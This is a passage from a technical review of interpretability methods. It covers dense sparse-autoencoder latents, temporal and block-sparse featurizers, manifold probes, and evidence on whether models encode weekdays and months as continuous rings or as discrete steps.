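Sun and colleagues tested this by training an SAE on layer 25 activations, removing the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also settled early in training and didn't fall afterward.

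In the workshop version, SAEs trained with different random seeds learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it, as expected if the loss can't identify the directions of variables that are always present. In Gemma, the dense subspaces of layers 10 to 22 largely overlap, even though each layer has its own SAE.

These tests show that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that each latent corresponds to one of the network's features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and removing the subspace would eliminate those too. They also expect dense latents to span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the network uses within it.

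Brian Chen and Josh Batson at Anthropic examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts what a network's layers compute instead of rebuilding an activation. They found plausible interpretations for six of the features, including content words, commas and likely ends of sentences. Given the size of the dictionary, they were surprised that these features had not split into rarer ones. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, a second latent has no benefit for a property that is simply present or absent, so the property can remain a single feature at any dictionary size. Chen and Batson found no opposed pairs, but they note that there is no reason to expect them, because a transcoder solves a different problem.

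### Variables that change slowly

An SAE treats each token separately, even though a topic or a speaker usually stays the same over many tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this is a mistaken assumption about language. As Olshausen and Field did, they read the sparsity penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

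P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

Here z₁ is the set of all latent strengths at the first token, and so on up to the last token T. Under the prior, these sets are independent draws from one distribution, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the 5th token as at the 500th.

Activations of two language models don't behave this way. Lubana and colleagues used activations at the same position in many texts to estimate their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. This dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics don't change over time. They also found that up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation lies in the span of the previous 500 activations. Chance explains only part of this, since 500 random vectors would account for about 22% of a random vector's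 variance in a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers per activation.

If the number of active latents is no larger than the local dimension of the activations, an SAE with low error provably must use different latents for some neighbouring points. This local dimension rises through a text, so an SAE with a fixed number of active latents should do this more often later in the text.

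The prior assumes independence across tokens, but the trained latents don't have to follow it. A latent for a topic can remain active for a whole paragraph, although the loss doesn't reward this continuity and the latent adds the same amount to it per token as if those tokens were scattered across many texts. The number of active latents can also grow with position under BatchTopK, JumpReLU or an L1 penalty, and only TopK fixes it for each token.

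Lubana and colleagues' alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part, both built from the same dictionary. An attention step computes the predictable part from earlier tokens. The novel part is an ordinary sparse code for what remains, and the sparsity limit applies only to it. A topic that lasts 200 tokens needs active latents on all 200 in an SAE, but with this method it may need active latents in the novel part only where the topic begins.

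Trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. Its normalised errors were 0.139 on stories, 0.139 on web text and 0.152 on code, compared with 0.152, 0.139 and 0.149 for the SAE. The result is modest because the predictable part can use any number of active latents. That part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own. Much of it may be an average that an SAE's offset represents without using any latents.

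The two parts separate slow changes from fast ones. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations over each text into slow and fast components with equal energy, and measured how closely each code matched them on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow component, and SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. In conversations, where every token belongs to one of two speakers, only the predictable code clearly separated user tokens from assistant tokens. It also changed smoothly over each conversation, while the SAE codes changed abruptly.

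Some of that smoothness comes from the design, because an attention step that averages over earlier tokens will smooth almost any sequence. Averaging SAE codes over the same stretch of text would be a fairer comparison. An intervention by Lubana and colleagues gives better evidence. They gave Gemma a list of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the list. They then replaced the last token's representation with that of another word. With the predictable code, the model's next-word predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words. No other code produced this effect.

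The method works better at some layers than at others. At layer 26 of a Llama model, the novel part came to dominate during training, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit late layers better. The method also leaves always-present variables that change quickly, such as part of speech, in the sparse code. It puts the slowly changing ones in a dense code, where a reader has to interpret the shape of the whole code instead of a short list of latents.

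### Position and depth in images

Every image patch has a position. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE with 32,000 latents, trained on the vision model DINOv2, in which an average of eight latents are active per token. Its frequently active latents are usually weak when active, and its rare ones are strong. Three latents stood out because they were active, at low strength, on a very large share of tokens. All three carry position. If they were active on every patch, they would take up three of the average eight active latents, although they contribute little to the length of the activation.

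The representation of position changes across layers. Fel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates at every layer and examined the subspace the probes used. In early layers the probes were almost perfect and the subspace had many dimensions, as if each place in the image had its own direction. By the last layers the subspace had shrunk to about two dimensions, roughly one for height and one for width. A dictionary would therefore need many latents to cover position in early layers, where they could tile it, and only a few in late layers, where they could be dense.

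In these images, patches of one object also form smooth gradients in plots of the leading principal components. Position doesn't account for these gradients, which barely changed when the researchers removed the position subspace.

Depth, the distance from the camera, also has a value at every patch, but the dictionary represents it less directly. The latents that matter most for predicting depth respond to cues such as converging lines, soft shadows and changes in texture, and some respond to a mixture of cues. Brightness is represented more clearly in a newer model, DINOv3, where a method that uses groups of directions assigns luminance its own group.

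### Removing dense latents

Dense latents take up little of the dictionary, so they might be harmless, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind regard them as a fault that better training would remove. Many dense latents seem impossible to interpret, and the researchers attribute these to the penalty on the number of active latents. That penalty depends only on the average frequency of the latents, so one latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to it as fifty that are each active on 1%.

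They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Up to a constant factor, if fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the new penalty is the sum over all latents of

fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

where f₀ sets how common a latent must be before the extra term matters. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated latents active on more than about 10% of tokens and left the frequencies of the others almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK. Automatic interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent is active, stayed the same or improved.

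A reader objected in a comment on the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* that dense latents may be the axes of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature. In that case, splitting them could raise the scores while moving the dictionary further from the network's own features. The formula supports this concern. With f₀ set to 0.1, the penalty for a variable that always has a value is 11 with one latent, 6 with an opposed pair, and 1.4 when the variable is divided evenly among 24 latents. The standard penalty is 1 for all three codes.

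The new penalty therefore strongly favours tiling a variable that follows a curve. If the variable follows a straight line, an SAE can make the latents rarer by combining position with something else, such as "late in a news story" and "late in a program". Such latents would be easy to label, and the better scores don't show whether the SAE has removed a fault or split a variable that the network stores as a single quantity.

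## Methods whose basic unit is a subspace or a curve

A penalty on frequent latents can change how finely an SAE divides a variable, but each latent still adds a multiple of one fixed direction. Some methods replace that direction with a low-dimensional subspace or a segment of a curve, so that one unit can represent many values of a variable. Researchers in vision and signal processing worked on this problem long before anyone trained SAEs on language models.

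### Grouped filters and sliding atoms

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) revised Olshausen and Field's model in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features*. Their method, *independent subspace analysis*, learns filters in groups of a preset size. It assumes that the groups are independent of one another and rarely active, but allows filters within a group to depend on each other.

Suppose a group has two filters for vertical stripes, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle from the other. Stripes of strength r and phase φ (their sideways position) produce the responses r cos φ and r sin φ. Their squares add up to r² at every phase, so the total shows that vertical stripes are present wherever they fall, while the separate responses still contain φ. Fel and colleagues point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that the learned groups' totals acquired this invariance to phase, which complex cells in the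 visual cortex also have.

In signal processing, the difficulty arises when a continuous quantity is represented using a dictionary with a fixed grid of values. Suppose a dictionary has one wave, or *atom*, for each whole number of cycles in a long recording. A pure tone of 20 cycles needs only one atom, but a tone of 20.5 cycles falls between two atoms, which each hold about 41% of its energy. It takes about 40 atoms to hold 99%, so a single tone looks like a signal with dozens of components. Chi, Scharf and colleagues (2011) analysed this *basis mismatch* in *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing* and observed that real sources can fall between grid points no matter how fine the grid is.

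Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli (2011) let the atoms slide, in *Recovery of Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals With Continuous Basis Pursuit*. If a pulse g(t) arrives a short time τ after a grid point, then approximately

g(t − τ) ≈ g(t) − τ·g′(t)

where g′ is the slope of the pulse. They give each grid point two atoms, g and g′, and reconstruct the pulse as a·g − b·g′. The ratio b/a estimates the delay. If the grid spacing is Δ, the constraints a ≥ 0 and |b| ≤ aΔ/2 keep each pair within half a step of its own grid point. The L1 penalty applies only to a, so sliding costs nothing.

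For a bell-shaped pulse with standard deviation Δ that arrives halfway between two grid points, using the pair instead of the nearest single atom reduces the missed energy from 11.8% to 0.7%. A second version replaces the straight-line approximation with an arc of a circle through three neighbouring copies of the pulse.

Continuous basis pursuit still divides the range of delays into intervals, but each unit also encodes a position within its interval. Delays require several intervals because copies of a short pulse at distant times don't overlap, so no small subspace contains them all. A circle of hues fits in a plane, so one unit could cover the whole circle.

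### A price per block

Fel and colleagues built units of that kind for neural networks. Their *block-sparse featurizers* sort the dictionary's directions into G blocks of b directions each and model an activation as

x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G·D_G + noise

Each D is a set of b perpendicular unit vectors, and each z is a list of b coordinates. Most of the lists contain only zeros.

Each variable has its own block, so the penalty per manifold that Fel and colleagues derived from their prior becomes a penalty per block. Each active block adds σ² ln(V(1 − p)/p) to half the squared error, and its coordinates add no further penalty. Here p is the share of inputs in which the variable is present, V is the volume of the ball over which its coordinates are uniformly distributed, and σ² is the noise variance.

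Other priors on the coordinates give different penalties. Under a Gaussian prior, the loss also penalises the squared length of each active block. If the prior density falls exponentially with a block's length, the result is the *group lasso*, a penalty on the sum of the blocks' lengths. Both penalties depend only on the blocks' lengths. Rotating a block's axes, and its coordinates to match, does not change its contribution to the reconstruction, so a penalty on separate coordinates would favour certain axes for no reason in the data.

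The penalty includes ln V, which depends on the units of the activations because V is a volume. Doubling every activation along with the noise would therefore change which blocks the formula selects. This happens because the formula compares the probability that a block is absent with a probability density for one exact position. Averaging over all possible positions of a present block removes the problem. When the noise is small compared with the ball, this replaces V with V/(2πσ²)^(b/2), which has no units. For weekdays in a disc of radius 1, with p = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the penalty rises from 5.7σ² to 8.5σ². It remains the same for every value of the variable, so the argument for counting blocks still holds.

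One block of two directions reconstructs every point of a circle, so when the loss penalizes the number of active blocks, adding blocks in the same plane can't lower it. Extra blocks don't raise it either if only one is active at each point, for example one block for each half of the circle. This penalty therefore removes the incentive to tile the circle with several blocks but doesn't prevent it.

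### Three encoders

Finding the best set of active blocks exactly is intractable in general. Fel and colleagues approximate it with a linear encoder, in three variants.

| Variant | Coordinates before selection | Selection | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | xW + c, with W and c learned freely | Keep the k longest blocks | Limited size for each decoder block |
| Grassmannian | γ·xDᵀ, with one learned scale γ | Keep the k longest blocks | Perpendicular, unit-length directions within each block |
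| Group Lasso | xW + c, with W and c learned freely | Shorten each block by its own threshold and drop those that reach zero | Penalty on the sum of the blocks' lengths |

Shortening a whole block preserves the value it represents. For example, a block with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5 and an angle of 53.1 degrees. Reducing its length by a threshold of 1 gives (2.4, 3.2), at the same angle. Shrinking each coordinate by 1, as an L1 penalty would, gives (2, 3) and changes the angle to 56.3 degrees.

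None of the variants uses a ReLU, so coordinates can have either sign and two directions are enough to cover a full circle.

### Reading presence and value

In a block-sparse code, the norm of a block's coordinate vector is meant to show whether a variable is present and how strongly. The coordinates show the variable's value. For weekdays arranged in a circle, for example, the angle would give the day. The axes within a block are arbitrary, so Fel and colleagues compute the principal components of each block's contributions and read the coordinates along those.

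One experiment used a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of three to study how DINOv3 represents lighting, a variable that can be controlled. Twelve 3D models were rendered with the sun at different positions around and above them, and the blocks were ranked by how consistently their contributions followed the lighting. One block tracked luminance and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both were active on all twelve models, so they respond to the lighting and not to the object. At every height of the sun, the length of the luminance block's contribution rose and fell with the true luminance as the sun moved around the models.

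This result is hard to reconcile with the rule for reading blocks, under which a block's length should indicate whether a feature is present. Luminance always has a value, and here the length encodes it. A single latent can also represent an amount, by how strongly it activates along a fixed direction. Fel and colleagues say an SAE would split lighting into one direction per region and intensity, but they don't report how an SAE responded to the same renders. The luminance block is good evidence that DINOv3 represents illumination separately from objects, but weaker evidence that illumination needs a block.

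Moving within a block can also steer a network. In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues found a 16-dimensional block for pretzels, and setting it to different points produced pretzels with different twists and braids. The images vary smoothly, but they are only examples and don't include a quantitative comparison with steering by an SAE.

### Known shapes, known answers

To test recovery, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each input was the sum of points on four shapes, without noise. The ambient dimensions of the shapes add up to about 237, so the shapes are in superposition, unlike the 48 shapes in the benchmark of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*.

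For each shape, they took the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block alone reconstructed. The three variants averaged an R² between 0.93 and 0.97. A TopK SAE reached 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per shape as the shape had ambient dimensions. The true subspaces gave a ceiling of 0.99. The data follow the featurizers' assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the encoders can find such structure when it exists.

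An independent test found a smaller advantage. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained a Grassmannian featurizer on data of the same design. It scored 0.77, against 0.36 for the separate latents of an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training, according to when they were active, raised its score to 0.65. When some shapes tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the Grassmannian featurizer's stayed at 0.77. Fel and colleagues' scores may be higher partly because they reported the best configuration from a sweep.

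Block methods can also split one variable across several blocks. Across ten training runs, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some shapes took one block in some runs and two in others. Neither doubling nor halving the number of blocks prevented this. Allowing eight active blocks for four shapes made every shape take several blocks. When two blocks shared a shape, they were usually nearly perpendicular, and each covered part of the shape's variation. Every shape took a single block in at least one run, so one block could capture any of the shapes.

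Their remedy makes blocks compete. For each input, it skips a block if its subspace overlaps too much with that of a longer block already chosen, which pushes each of the two to reconstruct the whole shape alone. The share of well-recovered curved shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90. On DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that relates images to text, they used ordinary blocks of three and found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen set of features.

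### Counting bits

Reconstruction error can't show which block size is right, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. If k of G blocks are active, it is

L(x) = log₂(number of ways to choose k of G blocks) + L(coordinates) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N

The residual is what the blocks don't explain, and N is the number of tokens over which the bits needed to encode the dictionary are spread. Encoding a coordinate with variance s² takes roughly ½·log₂(s²/δ) bits when the permitted error is δ.

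Grouping reduces the first term. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192, each with three directions, takes about 164 bits. If those directions were separate latents, naming the 48 active ones out of 24,576 would take about 497 bits.

To choose δ, Fel and colleagues gradually degraded DINOv3's activations and tested simple classifiers on them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until 20% of the variance was gone, but depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance. At 20% variance loss, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions across 96 Grassmannian configurations. When they allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three.

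The curves compare block sizes at a fixed number of blocks and of active blocks, so a dictionary with blocks of three has three times the directions and active coordinates of the SAE it is compared with. Encoding which blocks are active therefore takes the same code length for both, and the gain comes from a smaller residual. In the vanilla variant, the best block size was one (which is an SAE), two or three. Fel and colleagues call the minima shallow and trust only the general direction of the effect.

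A block of two to four dimensions can represent a variable described by a single number. An angle, for example, can need several dimensions if its circle bends out of a plane, as it does for curve orientation in an older vision model.

### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports SAE latents for orientations that those neurons do not cover. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 directions and found one block active for curves at every orientation.

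They then showed the network artificial curves at each orientation θ and recorded the block's contribution, which traces a closed loop. They split this loop into harmonics. Harmonic ω consists of the cosine and sine of ωθ and goes round its own plane ω times while the curve turns once. The first three harmonics contain 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic stays the same when the curve turns by 180 degrees, which may explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

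Sines and cosines can describe any loop, so the higher harmonics might have come from noise. To check, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance.

They conclude that the many SAE latents for curves are an artefact of the featurizer and don't reflect the network. The obvious objection is that the network's neurons tile orientation without any dictionary. The harmonics don't resolve this objection, because separately tuned neurons produce harmonics too. Suppose a layer has neurons with evenly spaced preferred orientations and identical bell-shaped responses with standard deviation s. Over a full cycle of θ, their responses trace a closed loop, and harmonic ω accounts for a share of the loop's variance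 proportional to exp(−ω²s²). The last column of the table uses s = 24 degrees, which gives the first two harmonics about the same ratio as in the network's raw response.

| Harmonic | Network's raw response | Block's contribution | Ring of bell-shaped neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 17% | 12% | 13% |
| 4 | 7% | 7% | 4% |

The match is rough, but a ring of tuned neurons clearly produces the kind of spectrum that Fel and colleagues found. Their test with random noise isn't evidence for or against this alternative. The loop and the ring are two descriptions of the same activations, like the curve and the ten latents for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

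The splitting is therefore partly an artefact. An SAE can fill the gaps between neurons with as many latents as its size and sparsity allow, so the number of latents is not a property of the network. But the neurons' own division of orientation is, because each neuron applies its nonlinearity separately, which can make its response narrower than the cosine that a linear readout of a circle gives. Calling that division an artefact too would require evidence that later layers use the loop as a whole, regardless of which neurons make it up. A block that is active at every orientation doesn't provide that evidence.

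### Regions and quadratic latents

Other methods use different units. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a language model's activation space into regions with a *mixture of factor analyzers*. This statistical model picks one region c for each activation and then sets

x = μ_c + W_c·z + noise

where μ_c is the centre of the region, W_c contains the few directions along which it varies, and z is a short list of random coordinates. Several such regions can cover a curve with flat pieces, much as sliding atoms cover a range of delays.

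The model allows only one region per activation, so it cannot represent an activation as the sum of a weekday and a month. On the synthetic shapes of Fel and colleagues, where each input is a sum of four points, it scored an R² of 0.38. When they kept its learned subspaces but summed the contributions of several, the R² rose to 0.88. They stress that this is a workaround, because it drops the model's assumption of one region per activation.

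*SMixAE* (Francel, 2026) sends each language model activation through many small expert networks. Each expert compresses the activation to a code of a few coordinates, and the method keeps the experts with the longest codes. It scored 0.71 on the same shapes, and the score rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues allowed coordinates of either sign and chose the experts separately for each input. Both repairs suggest that adding contributions and allowing negative coordinates matter more than the exact architecture.

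*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) keeps each latent as a single number but makes it quadratic, the product of two linear readings of the activation. A sum of such latents is again a quadratic function. For example, with perpendicular unit directions e₁ and e₂,

(e₁·x)² + (e₂·x)² = r²

at every point of a circle of radius r in their plane. One combined latent can thus signal that a cyclic variable is present whatever its value, exactly as grouped filters signal stripes at any phase. Combined latents can also pick out cones and bowl-shaped regions. The price is that x and −x give the same output, so on a circle of months centred on the origin no such latent could tell January from July.

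A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), limits the number of connections between quadratic latents and their combinations. This groups the latents during training, so there is no need to search afterwards for latents that are active together. The paper reports that shapes of more than one dimension are common in language models, and that different runs learn different individual latents but recover a stable subspace. The paper leaves testing how the model behaves with the latents removed to future work.

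*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines an SAE with a *variational autoencoder*, whose encoder adds noise to each coordinate. Unneeded coordinates can become pure noise during training, so the number that remain informative estimates the dimension of the data. The deep encoder and decoder can also straighten a curve, which a linear decoder can't do. Lu, Zhu and colleagues report sparser codes than SAEs of equal capacity, without worse reconstruction, on data that include language model activations. But their theory of recovery applies to data in which each point lies on one of several manifolds, and each activation is probably a sum of points from several manifolds. A deep decoder also lacks the fixed subspace that makes a block easy to remove or steer.

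### A probe for a variable with known values

If researchers already know the variable, they can fit its curve directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a method for this, the *Manifold Probe*. An ordinary linear probe for the year looks for a direction w such that w·x is close to the year itself. The Manifold Probe also learns which function of the year to predict. For activations xᵢ with known values vᵢ, it chooses a function f, a direction w and an offset c to minimise

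the sum over i of (f(vᵢ) − w·xᵢ − c)², plus penalties on the size of w and the roughness of f

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out the trivial answer f = 0. The probe then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it regresses the activations on each function to find the direction u that carries it. The fitted curve is

φ(v) = f₁(v)u₁ + f₂(v)u₂ + …

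For months on a plain circle, the functions would be a cosine and a sine.

Modell fitted the probe to activations of Llama 2-7b for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and for 17,381 places in the United States. He used half of each set for testing. The most predictable function of the release date was close to the year itself. Several others were also predictable, as one would expect if the years follow a bent curve. After he rotated the first five functions to make each one as sparse as possible, they roughly separated the decades. The functions for places similarly picked out many individual states. A linear readout can therefore get both a smooth scale and a set of separate bins from the same curve.

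To test whether Llama uses the curve, Modell added 100·φ(v) to the activation at the last token of a work's title, for each target year v. He repeated this at every layer for 1,400 works. The model became more likely to complete the release date with a year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and vanished by layer 20. It also depended heavily on the target year. The probability that the model answered with a year at all hardly changed, except for targets in the 1950s.

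The probe needs labels and a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. It also assumes that the variable is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates aren't independent of genre, so some of the fitted curve may represent the kinds of works that were common in each decade.

| Method | One unit | Combination of units | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
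| Block-sparse featurizer | Flat subspace | Several add up | No |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Flat region around a centre | One region per activation | No |
| SMixAE | Short code of one expert | Several add up | No |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic function | Sums form further quadratic functions | No |
| Variational hybrid | One coordinate of a deep network | Nonlinear decoder | No |
| Manifold Probe | Fitted curve or sheet | One target variable, with the rest as noise | Yes |

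### Blocks in language models

Block methods assume that a variable's values fit in a flat subspace no larger than a block, that different variables add up, and that few of them are present at once. They also treat tokens separately, as SAEs do. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity doesn't suit language or video directly, partly because activations in those settings depend on what came before. A shorter account by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, adds that other settings, such as robotics, may need their own variants. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has since presented one for robotics. It reports blocks for perception, language, body position and progress through a task, and an example in which many SAE latents tile a single helix.

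The most detailed test on language models is in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026). The paper first extends the argument for tiling to several active latents. If a variable fills a d-dimensional region, and k latents with k < d may be active, the number of directions needed for an error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). When d = 3, halving the error multiplies this lower bound by about 4 with one active latent and by about 1.4 with two.

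Their method, SASA, keeps the s longest groups of directions and adds a penalty that discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs. On GPT-2 Small they trained 4,096 groups of six directions with 20 groups active, and compared them with SAEs that had the same number of directions and the same budget of 120 active latents. The table gives averages over three runs and shows the best SAE result for each measure.

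| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's performance kept when the reconstruction replaces the activation | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Contribution of other units when the main ones underrepresent a family such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automatic interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The member-prediction test is the most relevant to continuous and cyclic variables. Dalili and Mahdavi chose one SASA group, or up to six SAE latents, for its ability to detect a family such as weekdays, then trained a linear classifier on its coordinates to identify the particular day. The SASA group more often contained enough information to do both. The SAE may hold the missing information in other latents, so the result measures how concentrated the information is, not how much of it the dictionary holds.

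SASA didn't remove splitting entirely. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 8 SASA groups and 77 SAE latents for their response to month names. The two dominant groups accounted for 67% of the activity across the 8 groups, and the twelve dominant latents accounted for 28% of the activity across the 77 latents. In one group, the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

Blocks can also merge separate variables. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within its six dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw the same problem in their synthetic data, where a block of three directions sometimes held three unrelated line segments. They tried to prevent it by mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, but all four of their methods for selecting among the blocks failed, because features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in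 training and stayed there. Blocks that are too small can split a single variable. The curve of character counts in Haiku spans about six dimensions, so a dictionary with blocks of three would have to divide it.

Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on Mistral. On prompts that call for a month, removing the component in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. On prompts where months were unlikely, adding a vector from that subspace raised their total probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. Weekdays gave similar results, and vectors from the wrong group or in random directions had little effect. Because these figures sum the probabilities of all twelve months or all seven days, they show that the groups control whether a month or weekday appears, but not whether moving around the ring inside a group changes which one.

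## Whether models treat these variables as continuous

A smooth curve will pass through any twelve points, or any seven, so the ring of months that Dalili and Mahdavi found in Mistral-7B doesn't show that the points between the months mean anything. If a network treats a variable as continuous, two further things should hold:

- *Occupancy*: some natural inputs have activations between those of neighbouring values, and they are the inputs one would expect. For example, "late on Monday" might lie between Monday and Tuesday.
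- *Response*: when someone moves an activation to a point between two values, the network's output changes as an intermediate value would require.

Whether a network treats the day of the week as continuous affects how to judge an SAE with one latent per weekday. Those latents match the network's features if it has seven separate states, but if it has a single continuous variable, the SAE has split that variable into seven latents.

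### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues make the fullest case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the study that compared curved and straight paths between weekdays. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answer is a weekday, a month, a letter or an age, such as "What is four letters after m?" For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, and they fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They averaged the model's probabilities for all the possible answers in the same way, took square roots so that Euclidean distance would be a suitable measure, and fitted a second curve to the results.

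They then found that distances between answers along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve much better than straight-line distances did. To test cause and effect, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path between two answers and measured how far the model's output strayed from the output curve (lower is better).

| Variable | Distance match, along the curve | Distance match, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
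|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay closer to the activation curve than a straight path did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 versus 0.23 for letters.

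The method also works in two dimensions. In one experiment, each cell of a 5 by 5 grid had an arbitrary word, and the model was given a list of words from a random walk on the grid, so it could learn the layout only from that list. Moving the activations along one direction of a surface fitted to them changed the predicted row but not the column.

These results show that the order of the values affects the model's output, but they are weaker evidence about the space between values. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for each day in order, so steering along it from Thursday to Sunday has to pass through Friday and Saturday. A path of straight segments from each day to the next would do the same. The distances in the table are between averages, so they don't measure the arcs either. The output curve is interpolated, so halfway between an output with all its probability on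 Monday and one with all of it on Tuesday, it gives each day a probability of one half, whether or not any natural prompt produces that output.

One would also expect a smooth response so close to the output. Suppose the remaining layers only compute the logits linearly, and the gap between the logits for Monday and Tuesday falls steadily from 4.6 to −4.6 along the path. The probability of Monday then falls from 99% to 1%, and the drop from 90% to 10% takes up about half of the path. Any two answers would blend in this way, including two with no intermediate value.

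### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested directly whether the weekday ring is continuous. They fitted the same kind of curve but changed the activation much earlier in the network, at layer 2 on the weekday's own token. They used neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the final full stop.

Equal steps around the ring changed the model's output and later activations very little near each weekday and much more between weekdays. This contrast grew over the layers, which suggests that successive layers sharpen it.

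The staircase fits earlier findings about *activation plateaus*, regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers. Natural activations tend to lie in these regions, which are separated by sensitive boundaries. Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes for a tiny change in each number at layer 2. The overall size of this table measures sensitivity to changes in all directions combined. Inside the ring and some way beyond it, sensitivity in Llama had seven minima, one at each weekday. Each minimum extended along a line from the centre through the weekday.

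The table gives the ratio of sensitivity between weekdays to sensitivity at them. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

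The effect is large only for pushes along the ring. A plateau should be flat in every direction, but for pushes in other directions, the days are only slightly flatter than the arcs in Llama and Mistral, and there is no difference in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for seven plateaus is therefore weaker than the evidence for seven steps.

The steps might arise only because the model has to express a weekday as one of seven words. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output probabilities. The response shrank, but its seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were no more similar to weekday names than random tokens were.

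Steps in the model's response alone don't settle whether the ring is continuous, though, because later layers may sort the activation into one of seven days even if early layers hold a continuous angle. So whether activations fall on the arcs between days matters as much as how the model responds.

### What lies between two days

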